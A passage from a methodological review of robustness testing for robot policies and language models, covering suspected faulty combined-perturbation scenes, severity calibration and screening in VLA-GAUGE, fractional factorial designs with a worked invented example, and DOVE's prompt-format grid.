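That conclusion assumes that a capable robot could still complete the combined tasks. The three combinations with S09 give reason to doubt this. With S09 alone, the five policies' success rates range from 69.6 to 87.5%. In the three combinations, all 15 scores lie between 9.2 and 12.9%, and four are exactly 12.5%, or one task in eight. Policies with different designs and strengths would not normally have such similar failure rates. A simpler explanation is that the combined scenes are infeasible or faulty for most of the eight tasks.

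This inference can't be confirmed from the published data, because the paper doesn't report results by task for the combinations. The successes could be spread over all eight tasks. The percentages fit 240 attempts per combination, apparently 30 for each task. If so, 12.9% is 31 successes, and at least one came from a second task. The other seven tasks therefore can't all be impossible, although they could be nearly so.

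The kinds of changes involved also make a true interaction less likely. New paint cannot make an opening narrower, yet combining S09 with new paint gives the same result as combining it with a timing fault between arm and gripper. New paint does little damage in the two combinations that include neither S09 nor an already severe perturbation. An interaction could still occur if S09 left so little room for error that any further disturbance caused a failure, but new paint would then have to reduce Cosmos Policy's success as much as it does the weaker policies', even though Cosmos Policy succeeds 87.5% of the time with S09 alone and 99.2% with new paint alone.

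The combined scenes may use a different or defective version of the clearance change. One hint comes from LingBot-VA, a policy outside the group of five. It succeeds in 98.5% of unperturbed attempts but averages 12.1% with S09 alone, scoring 48.3% in one suite and zero in the other three. This could reflect a real weakness with tight openings, but it could also occur if LingBot-VA was tested on the same faulty scenes as the combinations.

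Another pair deviates in the opposite direction. An object blocking the receiver (D03) alone reduces all five policies' success rates to roughly 20%. When the arm is also displaced, their success rates are 60.0 to 80.8%, close to those with the displacement alone. The displacement may disrupt the timing of the blockage, or the blocking object may clear sooner in the combined version. Either way, the combined condition does not seem to contain the same two perturbations as the single tests.

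The human validation probably missed such problems, because it seems to have covered only single perturbations. The authors reviewed 1,648 perturbed tasks in six rounds, watching π0.5 attempt each task twice per round. Of these tasks, 335 belong to the evaluation set. Eight tasks with 42 single perturbations each make 336, and the paper excludes one that doesn't apply, which accounts for all 335. The 20 combinations would have added about 160 more. This too is an inference, since the paper does not say outright that the reviewers skipped the combinations.

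### Controls that would settle the question

A human operator could attempt all 24 scenes (three combinations for each of eight tasks) with the same objects, timing faults and time limit. One success in a scene would show that it is feasible and that the policies' failures there are due to the policies themselves. A scripted robot could run the same check with less effort, but its failure would be weaker evidence that a scene is infeasible, because its planned path may not suit the altered scene.

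Other benchmarks include such checks. For *RoboWits* (2026), a set of robot puzzles, three people controlled the simulated robot remotely and solved all 60 tasks in a random sample, with a limit of two minutes per trial. *MRBench* (2026), which tests teams of robot arms, uses scripted reference teams, and these succeed in all 312 feasible scenes. The scripts were also run in 96 scenes without one of the necessary arms, and every attempt failed, as it should.

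Two further checks would need no operator. The first is to publish the combined results by task, which would show whether one task supplies nearly all the successes. The second is to run S09 by itself through the software that builds the combinations. If success fell from 70% to 12% without a second perturbation, the supposed interaction would be a fault in the test. Without these checks, a developer might spend weeks training a robot to handle repainted containers even though the paint did not cause the failures.

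In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified 56 scenes in which all 12 tested models failed every attempt under combined perturbations. At least some of these scenes were feasible. In 45 of them, automated replay produced 50 successful runs each, with the simulator checking that the robot had reached the goal. They then trained π0.5 on those 45 scenes and altered versions of them, and its robustness score on the other 11 rose by 31.8 points.

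### Calibrating severity one change at a time

To choose which combinations to test, Xiao and colleagues first measure perturbations one at a time, then screen a small number of combinations, and finally run the selected ones on every model and scene. Their perturbations fall into three categories: visual information, spatial structure and control execution. These contain 11 factors, such as the camera, with 33 adjustable attributes, such as the camera's distance. All 268 settings of these attributes passed a check that the perturbed task would still run and keep its original goal.

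Testing every setting on every model would take many runs, so the first two stages use only two reference models, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which had the best unperturbed scores. These stages use 18 of the benchmark's 270 scenes, with one easy, one medium and one hard scene for each of six abilities. The single tests therefore cover 268 × 18 = 4,824 perturbed tasks.

Xiao and colleagues use the R-Score, the percentage of its unperturbed performance that a model retains. For each attribute, they keep the setting with the lowest average R-Score and the setting on which the two models differ most. They rank attributes by their average score at these settings, and factors by the average score of their attributes.

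Depending on the setting, the average R-Score ranges from 89.0 down to 13.6 when the robot's starting state changes, and from 90.9 down to 30.4 when noise is added to its movements. Under diffuse lighting, it never falls below 91.7. Testing each factor at a single arbitrary setting could easily reverse the ranking of starting state and movement noise.

This calibration selects damaging settings, so the perturbations that are later combined are often far from mild on their own. Picking the lowest of several noisy averages also tends to exaggerate a perturbation's effect.

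Sawada and Kasahara calibrated severity in physical terms instead. They divided each change by a fixed scale for that parameter and set its overall size to 2, 4 or 8 units. For errors in carrying out commands, these levels make the arm miss its intended path by about 10, 20 or 40 millimeters. Severity therefore does not depend on the models under test, but different perturbations at the same level may not be equally difficult. Paraphrases have no physical scale, so their three levels are progressively heavier rewrites.

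### Choosing the combinations

In the second stage, the most sensitive factor in each of the three categories represents that category. There are seven ways to include one, two or all three categories, and Xiao and colleagues keep one combination of each size.

They then add factors within each retained set, starting with the least sensitive factor from every included category and adding the rest in order of increasing sensitivity. For each factor, they use only its most harmful attribute, at one of the settings kept earlier. This produces 15 candidate combinations, from which they select one for each number of categories.

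The selection rule looks for combinations that harm both reference models. If R is a model's average R-Score, its degradation is D = max(0, 1 − R/100). The rule takes the harmonic mean of the two degradations, which is

2 / (1/D₁ + 1/D₂)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With control perturbations only, π0.5 had an R-Score of 34.8 and DeepThinkVLA 15.5 in the category screening. Their degradations are 0.652 and 0.845, with a harmonic mean of 0.736. A combination that cost one model everything and the other only 10% would score just 0.18, although its ordinary average would be 0.55.

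The rule rejects any combination on which both models score zero, if a less severe candidate is available. It rejected two of the 15 candidates, one of which apparently combined all 11 factors. This avoids the complete floor effect that limits the Colosseum's combined condition, but the rule still favors combinations with scores close to zero.

The first two screening stages use 268 + 7 + 15 = 290 configurations, far fewer than the 2,048 needed to test every on/off combination of 11 factors at only one setting each. At 50 attempts per model and scene, these stages still require 522,000 attempts. The final stage applies three combinations to all 270 scenes, which gives 810 perturbed tasks and adds 486,000 attempts across the 12 models.

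### Results of the joint tests

| Categories | Factors in the selected combination | Mean R-Score, 12 models | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2: action noise, robot starting state | 16.5 | 43.0 |
| Two | 4: target size, action noise, image shift, camera height | 8.5 | 17.7 |
| Three | 8: target size, background, action noise, image occlusion, light direction, image shift, color of the placed object, image noise | 2.9 | 4.9 |

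The models retain very little of their performance, and even less as the number of categories rises. Xiao and colleagues organize the results by category, but the number of factors also rises, from two to four to eight. The first combination also includes the change in starting state, which the other two leave out. We therefore can't tell from the decline whether combining factors from different categories does more harm than combining the same number from one category.

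The table also does not establish an interaction. Action noise and the starting state can each be severe alone, so a low joint score might only reflect their separate effects added together. The paper does not compare the joint scores with predictions from the single tests at the selected settings. This comparison would not require testing more combinations, because the first stage already measured those settings on the reference models.

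Model rankings are also uncertain when scores are near zero. GR00T1.5 has the highest R-Score under the eight-factor combination, at 7.7, compared with 4.9 for π0.5. But GR00T1.5 succeeded in only 14.2% of unperturbed attempts and π0.5 in 57.0%. If the R-Score is the average success rate with perturbations divided by the average without them, GR00T1.5 succeeds about 1% of the time under the combination and π0.5 nearly 3%.

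### Whether the screening would discard a harmless-looking change

A tester who kept only the perturbations with large single effects would drop S13, the change of appearance, because it lowers π0.5's score by less than one point. That tester would then miss the collapse that occurs when S13 is combined with S09, if that collapse is real. Xiao and colleagues recognize that overly aggressive screening may miss dependencies between categories, and their procedure partly prevents this. It adds factors in order from least to most sensitive, so one that seems harmless alone is added early instead of being discarded.

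Attributes do not have this protection, because only 11 of the 33 are used in the combinations, one for each factor. If color and size were attributes of the same factor and size did more damage alone, color would never appear in a combination. The choice of setting has the same weakness. When every color is almost harmless alone, small chance differences determine which one is used in the combinations, and it may not be the color that does harm when combined with something else.

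Screening by category can also prevent a harmful pair from being tested on its own. S09 would probably count as a spatial change and S13 as a visual one, but the selected two-category combination joins spatial and control changes. S09 and S13 would therefore appear together only in the three-category sequence, which always includes at least one control perturbation.

Even there, the results could suggest the wrong cause. The appearance change would be added early and have little visible effect. Success would collapse when the clearance change was added later, so the clearance change would seem responsible. Only a leave-one-out test would show that the appearance change was also necessary. Testing every factor in the selected eight-factor combination this way would take eight more configurations, or 14,400 attempts on the two reference models and 18 scenes.

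## Seven perturbations in eight configurations: a fractional factorial design worked through

Xiao and colleagues built their combinations by adding factors in a fixed order, so the apparent effect of each one depended on what was already present. A factorial experiment avoids this by turning each perturbation on in half the configurations and off in the other half, with the same mix of the other perturbations in both halves. The difference between the two halves' average results is that perturbation's main effect. For seven perturbations, a tester can do this with eight of the 128 possible configurations, the same number needed to test the model once without perturbations and once with each perturbation alone. However, with only eight configurations, the tester can't distinguish some interactions from main effects.

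### Origins in farming and industry

Fisher (1937) devoted a chapter of *The Design of Experiments* to factorial design, in which an experimenter varies several factors (such as fertilizers) together instead of one by one. In *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements*, Finney (1943) introduced designs that use only a chosen fraction of the combinations. His later article, *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, states that every effect in such a design has one or more aliases, so the experimenter can't tell whether the effect or one of its aliases caused a difference in yields.

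Robin Plackett and Peter Burman developed a related family of designs during the Second World War, when work on an anti-aircraft fuse required them to study many variables at once. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) explains that these designs exist when the number of runs is a multiple of four. They handle up to one factor fewer than the number of runs. Chemists use them for ruggedness tests, which are much like robustness tests and check whether changes in conditions alter the outcome of a laboratory procedure. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Experimental design and optimisation 4 Plackett Burman designs* recommends them for this purpose, but adds that they give information on single factors and not on interactions.

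*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) is the standard account of fractional designs with two settings per factor. The eight-configuration design below comes from that paper, with letters in place of its numbers.

### An invented test of a language model

This example is invented. A tester makes seven changes to a set of exam questions. A adds misspellings, B paraphrases the question, C changes its layout, D puts it in lowercase, E adds extra spaces, F inserts an irrelevant sentence, and G expands contractions. The model's true accuracy, which the tester doesn't know, is

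accuracy = 90 − 8a − 12bc

where a, b and c are 1 when A, B and C are on and 0 when they are off. Misspellings always cost 8 points. The paraphrase and the new layout cost nothing separately but 12 points together. The other four changes are harmless.

To build the design, the tester lists all eight combinations of A, B and C, with a plus for on and a minus for off, then multiplies these signs to set the other four: D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. Two minuses make a plus, so D is on whenever A and B are both on or both off. If we ignore sampling error for now, the scores are as follows.

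| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 90 |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 82 |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 90 |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 82 |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 90 |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 82 |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 78 |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 70 |

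Each perturbation is on in four configurations. Within those four, every other perturbation is on twice and off twice, and the same holds for the four in which it is off. The main effect of A is therefore

(82 + 82 + 82 + 70)/4 − (90 + 90 + 90 + 78)/4 = 79 − 87 = −8

The same calculation gives −6 for B, −6 for C, −6 for F, and 0 for D, E and G. The values for B and C are correct main effects, since each lowers the score by 12 points when the other is on and has no effect when the other is off. But F, which adds irrelevant sentences, has no effect in any configuration, so a tester who took its estimate at face value would start protecting the model against it needlessly.

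### The aliases of F

F is on in configurations 1, 2, 7 and 8, the same four in which B and C are both on or both off. A tester therefore estimates F's effect and the interaction between B and C from the same comparison, those four configurations against the other four, so the −6 could come from either.

Estimating an interaction from plus and minus signs gives half the value of the earlier formula for two perturbations. For B and C, that formula gives 78 − 90 − 90 + 90 = −12, which corresponds to −6 here.

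Multiplying columns reveals the other aliases. Any column multiplied by itself is all pluses and drops out, so DE = (AB)(AC) = BC, and AG = A(ABC) = BC. The estimate labeled F is really the sum

F + BC + DE + AG

plus interactions among three or more perturbations. The full design has 128 effects, counting the overall average, and eight configurations can give only eight separate numbers. Each number is therefore a sum of 16 effects.

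The result is also harder to interpret because B, C and F are interchangeable. Since F = BC, B = CF and C = BF as well. The eight scores fit four separate main effects, but they fit just as well if A acts independently and any two of B, C and F have main effects and interact. Asking more questions in each configuration would make the tester more certain of the −6 but would not distinguish between these explanations.

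### Reversing every sign

The usual remedy is to run eight more configurations with all the signs reversed. Configuration 1, for example, had D, E and F on, so its reverse has A, B, C and G on. In the same order, the new scores are 70, 78, 82, 90, 82, 90, 82 and 90. The last score is for the clean questions, because configuration 8 was the full stack.

Reversing every sign flips the column for F but not the product of B and C, because the two reversals cancel. The new estimate for F is therefore F − BC − DE − AG, which equals +6. Half the sum of the old and new estimates gives the main effect without any pairwise interactions, and half the difference gives the sum of the three interactions.

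| Perturbation | Original eight | Reversed eight | Main effect | Sum of pairwise interactions | Pairs in that sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 | BD, CE, FG |
| B | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 | AD, CF, EG |
| C | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 | AE, BF, DG |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AB, CG, EF |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AC, BG, DF |
| F | −6 | +6 | 0 | −6 | BC, AG, DE |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | AF, BE, CD |

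F is no longer a suspected cause of the failures, and the seven main effects are correct. Each group of eight averages 83%. Comparing the two averages is a useful check when the model runs on someone else's servers. If the provider changed the model between the groups and accuracy fell by the same amount in every configuration of the second group, the averages would differ but the main effects would not change.

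The −6 in the row for F could still come from an interaction between B and C, between A and G, or between D and E. The zeros in the other rows are not conclusive either, since two interactions of opposite sign could cancel out.

### Choosing the extra configurations

The obvious next test is the paraphrase and the new layout with everything else off, but it would be useless for this purpose. The estimates so far imply

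accuracy = 83 − 4x_A − 3x_B − 3x_C − 3x_i x_j

where x is +1 for on and −1 for off, and i and j are the pair that interacts. With only B and C on, the product is +1 for all three candidate pairs. A and G are both off, as are D and E, and two minuses make a plus.

| Configuration | Predicted if B and C interact | If A and G interact | If D and E interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C only | 78 | 78 | 78 |
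| A alone | 82 | 88 | 82 |
| B alone | 90 | 84 | 84 |

Testing A alone and B alone distinguishes the three explanations. The true accuracies are 82% and 90%, which fit only an interaction between B and C. The same two tests work if more than one of the three pairs contributes, because together with the known total of −6 they give three equations for three unknowns. This assumes that the other interactions are negligible.

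The investigation takes 18 configurations instead of 128. At 500 questions each, that is 9,000 answers instead of 64,000.

Box and Hunter describe another follow-up that would have worked here in 16 configurations, which is to reverse the signs of a single perturbation. This separates that perturbation's main effect and all its pairwise interactions from everything else. If the tester reversed only B, the estimate for F would again change from −6 to +6, but this time the change could come only from the interaction between B and C. But the other main effects would remain mixed with some interactions. For example, A's estimate would still include CE and FG. Reversing one perturbation is a good choice when the original eight results already point to it. Otherwise, reversing all seven is safer.

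### A factory with the same problem

Box and Hunter give a real example from a manufacturing unit where filtration took far too long. The staff listed seven possible causes, mostly ways the unit differed from other plants, and tested them in eight runs. Three changes appeared to shorten filtration time: well water by 10.9 minutes, a higher temperature by 16.6, and slower addition of caustic soda by 22.8.

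Eight runs with every sign reversed showed that temperature was not the cause, since its main effect was only −0.4 minutes. The large value had come from three interactions that totaled −16.2 minutes, including the one between the water supply and the speed of adding caustic soda. Those two factors had the largest main effects, at −6.7 and −19.2, so Box and Hunter considered their interaction by far the most likely explanation. The plant then changed only the water and the speed of addition, and filtration took about 40 minutes.

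Those trials confirmed that the fix worked, but they could not identify the interaction because, as with "B and C only", the predicted time is about 43 minutes whichever of the three pairs is responsible. A run with slow addition and the usual water would have been more informative, because its predicted time is about 65 minutes if the water and the speed of addition interact, and 49 if one of the other pairs does. The plant's staff did not need to know which pair was responsible, but a developer who wants to repair an interaction in a model does.

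### Resolution

Statisticians grade fractions by resolution, written as a Roman numeral, which describes the effects that are aliases of one another.

| Resolution | Main effects | Pairwise interactions | Configurations for seven perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Separate from one another, but mixed with pairs | Mixed with main effects and with one another | 8 |
| IV | Separate from pairs | Mixed with one another | 16 |
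| V | Separate from pairs | Separate from one another, but mixed with triples | 64 |

The original eight configurations have resolution III, and adding the reversed eight raises it to IV. With five perturbations, 16 configurations are enough for resolution V. With seven, the smallest standard fraction with at least resolution V uses half of all the combinations. That fraction also separates two-way interactions from three-way interactions.

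Resolution IV designs need relatively few configurations even for large suites. Box and Hunter list one for 16 factors in 32 runs. The Colosseum used 16 configurations for its 14 perturbations. Using 32 in such a design would have separated main effects from all pairwise interactions on the tasks where every perturbation applies. At 25 episodes per configuration, the standard error of a main effect on one task would be at most 3.5 points, whereas the difference between one clean and one perturbed configuration can have a standard error of 14 points. However, most configurations would have about seven perturbations on at once, and a weak model might fail so often that success rates would differ little between configurations.

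*Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) notes that in "geometric" Plackett-Burman designs, where the number of runs is a power of two, any two effects are either fully aliased or completely separate. The eight-run design is one of these. With 12 runs, every main effect instead contains a portion of many interactions. In the invented case, each of the five perturbations other than B and C would pick up a third of the BC interaction, an error of 2 points in either direction. That error is easier to overlook than a false −6, but less likely to lead a developer to the wrong cause.

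Box and Bisgaard point out that the 12-run design has a compensating advantage. Whichever three of its 11 possible factors turn out to matter, its runs include all eight combinations of those three, four of them twice. The eight-run design includes all eight combinations for only 28 of its 35 possible sets of three factors. For B, C and F, for example, it includes only four combinations, each twice.

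### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

A tester can interpret a small fraction only by assuming that most of the possible effects are negligible. Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, distinguish two forms of this assumption, called sparsity. Under effect sparsity, only a small proportion of main effects and interactions matter. Under factor sparsity, only a few factors matter, but those few may interact in any way. A design of resolution R contains every combination of any R − 1 factors, so the 16-configuration design works for a suite in which at most three perturbations have any effect, as in the invented case.

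Some experimenters instead decide beforehand which interactions are plausible. Box and Meyer describe a Japanese welding experiment with nine factors, whose designers allowed for interactions between four of the 36 possible pairs. Box and Meyer object that someone who needs an experiment to find the important main effects can hardly be expected to guess the important interactions.

Hierarchy is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than pairwise interactions, and pairwise interactions larger than those among three or more factors. Box and Hunter justify it by smoothness, since a response that changes gradually tends to have few complicated interactions. Severe perturbations can violate the assumption. When their separate losses add up to more than the clean score, as in the Colosseum, the interactions on the percentage scale must be large, because the combined score can't fall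 below zero. The assumption is more reasonable for milder perturbations.

Box's *Integration of Techniques in Process Development* presents the same weakness as a game in which the reader picks an experimental strategy and a devil's advocate picks the worst possible reality for it. The advocate chooses large interactions against one-factor-at-a-time testing, and large interactions among three factors against fractional factorials.

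Heredity is the assumption that an interaction is likely only when its members have main effects. A strict version requires main effects for both members, and a weaker version requires a main effect for at least one. In the invented case, the strict version selects the pair B and C, while the weaker version also allows the pair A and G. Assuming heredity would have given the right answer without the two extra configurations.

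We can rely on heredity even though the most worrying interactions involve perturbations that are harmless alone, because such perturbations can still have main effects. B and C each cause no drop alone but have a main effect of −6. If π0.5's collapse under the combined changes of appearance and clearance was genuine, appearance had a main effect of about −29 points across the four on/off settings of those two changes, so a factorial screen would have kept appearance.

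Heredity fails when one perturbation reverses another's effect. If lowercase text lowers the score by 6 points without extra spaces and raises it by 6 with them, its average effect is zero. Box and Hunter warn that the lack of a main effect does not rule out an interaction, and they leave that possibility open for their filtration plant.

### Why the averages are more precise

If each configuration has n independent questions and accuracy is near p, the variance of one score is σ² = p(1 − p)/n. A single-perturbation drop is the difference between two scores, so its standard error is √2 × σ. A main effect from eight balanced configurations is the difference between two averages of four scores each. Its variance is σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2, so its standard error is σ/√2, half that of the single-perturbation drop.

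At 85% accuracy and 500 questions per configuration, σ is about 1.6 points. Both designs use 4,000 answers, but the standard error is about 2.3 points for one-at-a-time testing and 1.1 for the balanced design. The balanced design is more precise because every answer contributes to the estimates of all seven main effects, whereas an answer from a single-perturbation test contributes to only one. One-at-a-time testing improves a little if the clean configuration gets more questions, since it enters every comparison, but even the best division of the 4,000 questions lowers the standard error only to about 2.1 points.

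One-at-a-time tests of the invented model would correctly show a loss of 8 points from misspellings (A) and nothing from the other six perturbations, but adding up these losses would give a prediction of 82% for the full stack, when the true figure is 70%. If the tester then removed one perturbation at a time from the full stack, the score would rise by 8 points without A, 12 without B, 12 without C and zero for the rest. Together, the two sets of results would identify B and C as the harmful pair, since neither does harm alone but both are necessary for the extra loss.

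That simpler plan takes 16 configurations, as many as the original and reversed fractions together. Its drops and gains have standard errors of 2.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the main effects from the factorial design. But it is easier to explain, and it may be good enough for a large interaction between two perturbations.

The saving in configurations also matters less for language models than it did in a factory. For any balanced two-level design with M answers in total, the standard error of a main effect is

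2 × √(p(1 − p)/M)

The formula does not include the number of configurations. A tester who can collect 4,000 answers could run all 128 configurations with about 31 questions each. Each configuration's score would be very noisy, with a standard error of more than 6 points, but the main effects would be as precise as before and would have no aliases. This is better than using eight configurations if software can apply any combination of perturbations at no extra cost. A fractional design saves money when each configuration adds a cost, for example because someone must check that the altered questions still have the same answers, rebuild a robot's surroundings or train a new model.

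### Right-or-wrong answers and repeated questions

The usual formulas assume independent observations. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, gives two conditions for treating answers scored right or wrong as independent trials of the same kind. First, earlier prompts must not influence later ones, so the tester should check what remains in the model's context. Second, the trials within a configuration must be interchangeable, which means controlling the conditions that affect difficulty.

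Testers normally run the same questions in every configuration, so the answers to each question are correlated. This makes the estimated effect more precise, because a hard question lowers all the scores and cancels out of the comparison. To account for the correlation, the effect is calculated separately for each question, as the share of correct answers in the four "on" configurations minus the share in the four "off" ones. The standard error is the standard deviation of those values divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the correlation between any two answers to the same question is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 1.1 to 0.8 points. For one-at-a-time testing, it falls in the same proportion, from 2.3 to 1.6.

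Reusing questions also reduces the number of distinct questions from 4,000 to 500, so a perturbation that matters only for some rare kind of question may go unnoticed. The 4,000 answers are no longer independent, so an analysis that treats them as independent will give the wrong uncertainty.

Logistic regression is a common alternative to comparing percentages. It models the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), so its predictions always lie between 0 and 100%. This change of scale also changes the interactions. In the invented case, misspellings always lower accuracy by 8 percentage points, but they lower the log-odds by 0.68 when accuracy falls from 90 to 82% and by 0.42 when it falls from 78 to 70%, so they interact with the harmful pair on the log-odds scale.

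G is harmless, but because it is an alias of the interaction among A, B and C, it then receives an estimate of +0.07, as do D and E. F still receives −0.40. Logistic regression therefore does not remove aliasing. It also has trouble when every answer in a configuration is wrong, as in many of the Colosseum's combined tests, because the log-odds are then minus infinity.

### Perturbations that cannot go together

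A balanced design includes every on/off combination of any two perturbations. If two of them cannot be on together, like the language perturbations in Colosseum V2, the design will call for impossible configurations whichever signs are chosen.

Mutually exclusive perturbations can become settings of one factor, such as a factor with the four settings "no change", "paraphrase", "random words" and "missing instruction". In the eight-configuration design, the four combinations of signs in columns A and B can encode these settings. The factor also uses up column D, which is the product of A and B, so four columns remain for perturbations that are either on or off.

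Another restriction limits how many factors can be on at once. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study designs in which every configuration has the same number of factors on. Ordinary balanced fractions are generally impossible then, so they look for designs in which all factors appear about equally often, as do all pairs of factors. They applied the method to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on school-level mathematics problems. Each prompt contained three of 15 possible components, such as worked examples, which gives 455 possible prompts. They tested 21 of these on the same 200 problems.

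On average, each component appears in 4.2 of the 21 prompts. The prompts contain at most 63 different pairs, so at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs never occur together. A test this small can screen for components that help or hurt on average, but it provides little information about interactions. Because every prompt has exactly three components, adding one also means leaving out another, so the data can show only how components compare with each other, not what each contributes compared with an empty prompt.

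### Uses on AI systems in 2025 and 2026

There seem to be few published fractional factorial tests on AI systems, and the clearest ones vary the ingredients of a model or prompt, not the perturbations in a robustness suite. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to how a small language model was built and trained. He used a resolution V design with 16 of the 32 combinations and trained each model twice with different random seeds.

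One of the changes, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, reduced the prediction error, or loss, by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model, so a developer who tested changes one at a time would have kept it. Its main effect, the average over the 16 combinations, was a 0.002 increase in loss, which is within the margin of error.

The repeated runs also tested the sparsity assumption. With only one run per combination, Sengupta first estimated the noise from the spread of the effects, using a method that assumes most of them are negligible. The repeats showed that this estimate was about six times too high, because many of the effects were real. Repetition did not remove aliasing, so the largest pairwise estimate still includes the joint effect of the other three changes. Sengupta also warns that models trained on identical batches of data may have correlated errors, much like test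 configurations that share questions.

*Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) used orthogonal arrays, the family of balanced designs that includes these fractions, to compare prompt templates on a DeepSeek model. It varied prompt length and the detail of the model's assigned role mainly to keep them from distorting the effects of interest. The score subtracted a penalty for each token used, so a template could rank lower because its answers were worse or because they were longer.

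Other recent studies test every combination. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) scores every subset of a prompt's components, then estimates the components' separate and joint effects. *EO-Agents* (2026) uses all eight assignments of two language models to three roles in a system that proposes research hypotheses. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) reports a benchmark that crosses 30 tasks with two languages, six simulated users and four AI agents, with three runs of each combination, for 4,320 episodes in total. Full designs are practical in these studies because each has few factors or uses few settings for most of them.

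O'Brien comes closest to proposing designed experiments for robustness, although she does not report running one. Writing for military evaluators, she lists factors to vary when testing a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, including typos, jargon, false assumptions in the question, poorly scanned pages and misleading documents. She notes that even a simple system has too many factors to test them all, so evaluators must set priorities. Typos alone could take up much of a test, because she lists three kinds of affected word and seven kinds of error, which makes 21 versions before the number of typos varies. To fit typos into a two-level design, a tester would have to choose one version to represent "on", and the main effect would apply only to that version.

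## DOVE and Brittlebench: separating the effects of prompt changes in language models

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) ran a full factorial test of five choices about how to present a multiple-choice question to a language model, such as the option labels and the wording of the instruction. Its public dataset contains more than 250 million answers from five small open-weight models: three sizes of Llama, one OLMo model and Mistral 7B.

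### A complete grid of prompts

| Dimension | Examples | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the answer options | A B C, Roman numerals, Greek letters | 6 |
| Separator between options | new line, comma, "or" | 7 |
| Order of options | original, alphabetical, correct answer first | 6 |
| Wording of the instruction | "Please answer the following question" | 13 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | none, five | 2 |

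These values combine into 6 × 7 × 6 × 13 × 2 = 6,552 prompts for each question. Habba and colleagues sampled 100 random questions from each of 78 test sets, which gives about 51 million answers per model. Generating them all took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost more than $25,000 on rented machines.

Most of these dimensions have no "off" setting, so the analysis compares the average accuracy for each value. For a value v, such as Greek letters,

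A(v) = average accuracy over all configurations that use v

Here is an invented example with three kinds of label, two separators and two wordings, in per cent.

| Labels | New line, wording 1 | New line, wording 2 | Comma, wording 1 | Comma, wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 72 | 68 | 66 | 62 | 67 |
| Numbers | 70 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 67 |
| Greek | 66 | 62 | 50 | 46 | 56 |

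Greek letters average 11 points below capitals. Each row contains the same separators and wordings, so their effects cancel out when the rows are compared. Averaging the same 12 scores by separator gives 67.3% for new lines and 59.3% for commas. But Greek letters score 6 points below capitals with new lines and 16 points below with commas, an interaction that the averages don't show.

In DOVE, the average for each kind of label covers 1,092 configurations. For Mistral, the choice of wording changes the corresponding average by 8 points. The best kind of label differs between models. Greek letters give OLMo its highest average but rank third for Mistral.

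Habba and colleagues do not rank the five dimensions by importance. Ranking them by the gap between each dimension's best and worst values would be unfair, because the 13 wordings are more likely to include an extreme one than the two settings for worked examples.

In the paper's most dramatic result, the OLMo model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranges from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. Part of this range may come from the order of the options, since some configurations always put the correct answer first and others always put it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second.

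Worked examples narrow the spread of scores, so they interact with the other dimensions. But the spread remains above 20 points on all the test sets in that comparison, and on some the examples hardly reduce it.

### The cost of sampling at random

A tester with less money could run a random sample of the grid, but its precision depends on how the tester draws it. Suppose the question is whether one on/off change affects accuracy, while the prompts also vary in many other ways. With C configurations and n questions in each, half of the configurations having the change on, the standard errors are roughly

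balanced: 2 × √(s² / (nC))

random: 2 × √((τ² + s²/n) / C)

where s² is the variance of a single answer within a configuration and τ is the standard deviation of accuracy between configurations. The balanced design removes τ because the other dimensions take the same values on both sides of the comparison. This assumes that interactions are small. If accuracy is near 70% and τ is 10 points, s² is about 0.20.

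| Plan | Answers | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 16 balanced configurations, 100 questions each | 1,600 | 2.2 |
| 16 random configurations, 100 questions each | 1,600 | 5.5 |
| 16 random configurations, 1,000 questions each | 16,000 | 5.0 |
| A new random configuration for every question | 1,600 | 2.3 |

With only 16 random configurations, asking ten times as many questions barely improves precision, because the result still depends on which 16 were drawn. Drawing a new configuration for each question loses almost no precision. With a fixed set of configurations, a regression that includes the other dimensions can recover much of the lost precision, but only if the set is large enough. Estimating every main effect in DOVE takes 30 coefficients, including the overall average, so 16 configurations would be too few.

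Estimating main effects takes far fewer than 51 million answers. At 70% accuracy, 1,050 answers per wording would estimate the difference in accuracy between any two wordings with a standard error of 2 percentage points. All 13 wordings would need 13,650 answers, and the same answers would also work for estimating the effects of the other four dimensions.

Habba and colleagues also tested whether small samples could be used to find a good prompt. They compared several selection methods at various sample sizes, using prompts without worked examples. One method chose the value with the highest average score in each dimension separately. It did as well as a linear regression and better than picking the single prompt with the best observed score, which became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. The highest of thousands of noisy scores is often due to luck, and averaging over many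 prompts reduces that noise. The result suggests main effects are enough to find a good prompt for these models, but interactions could still be large in combinations the method avoids.

### Fifteen perturbations, one at a time

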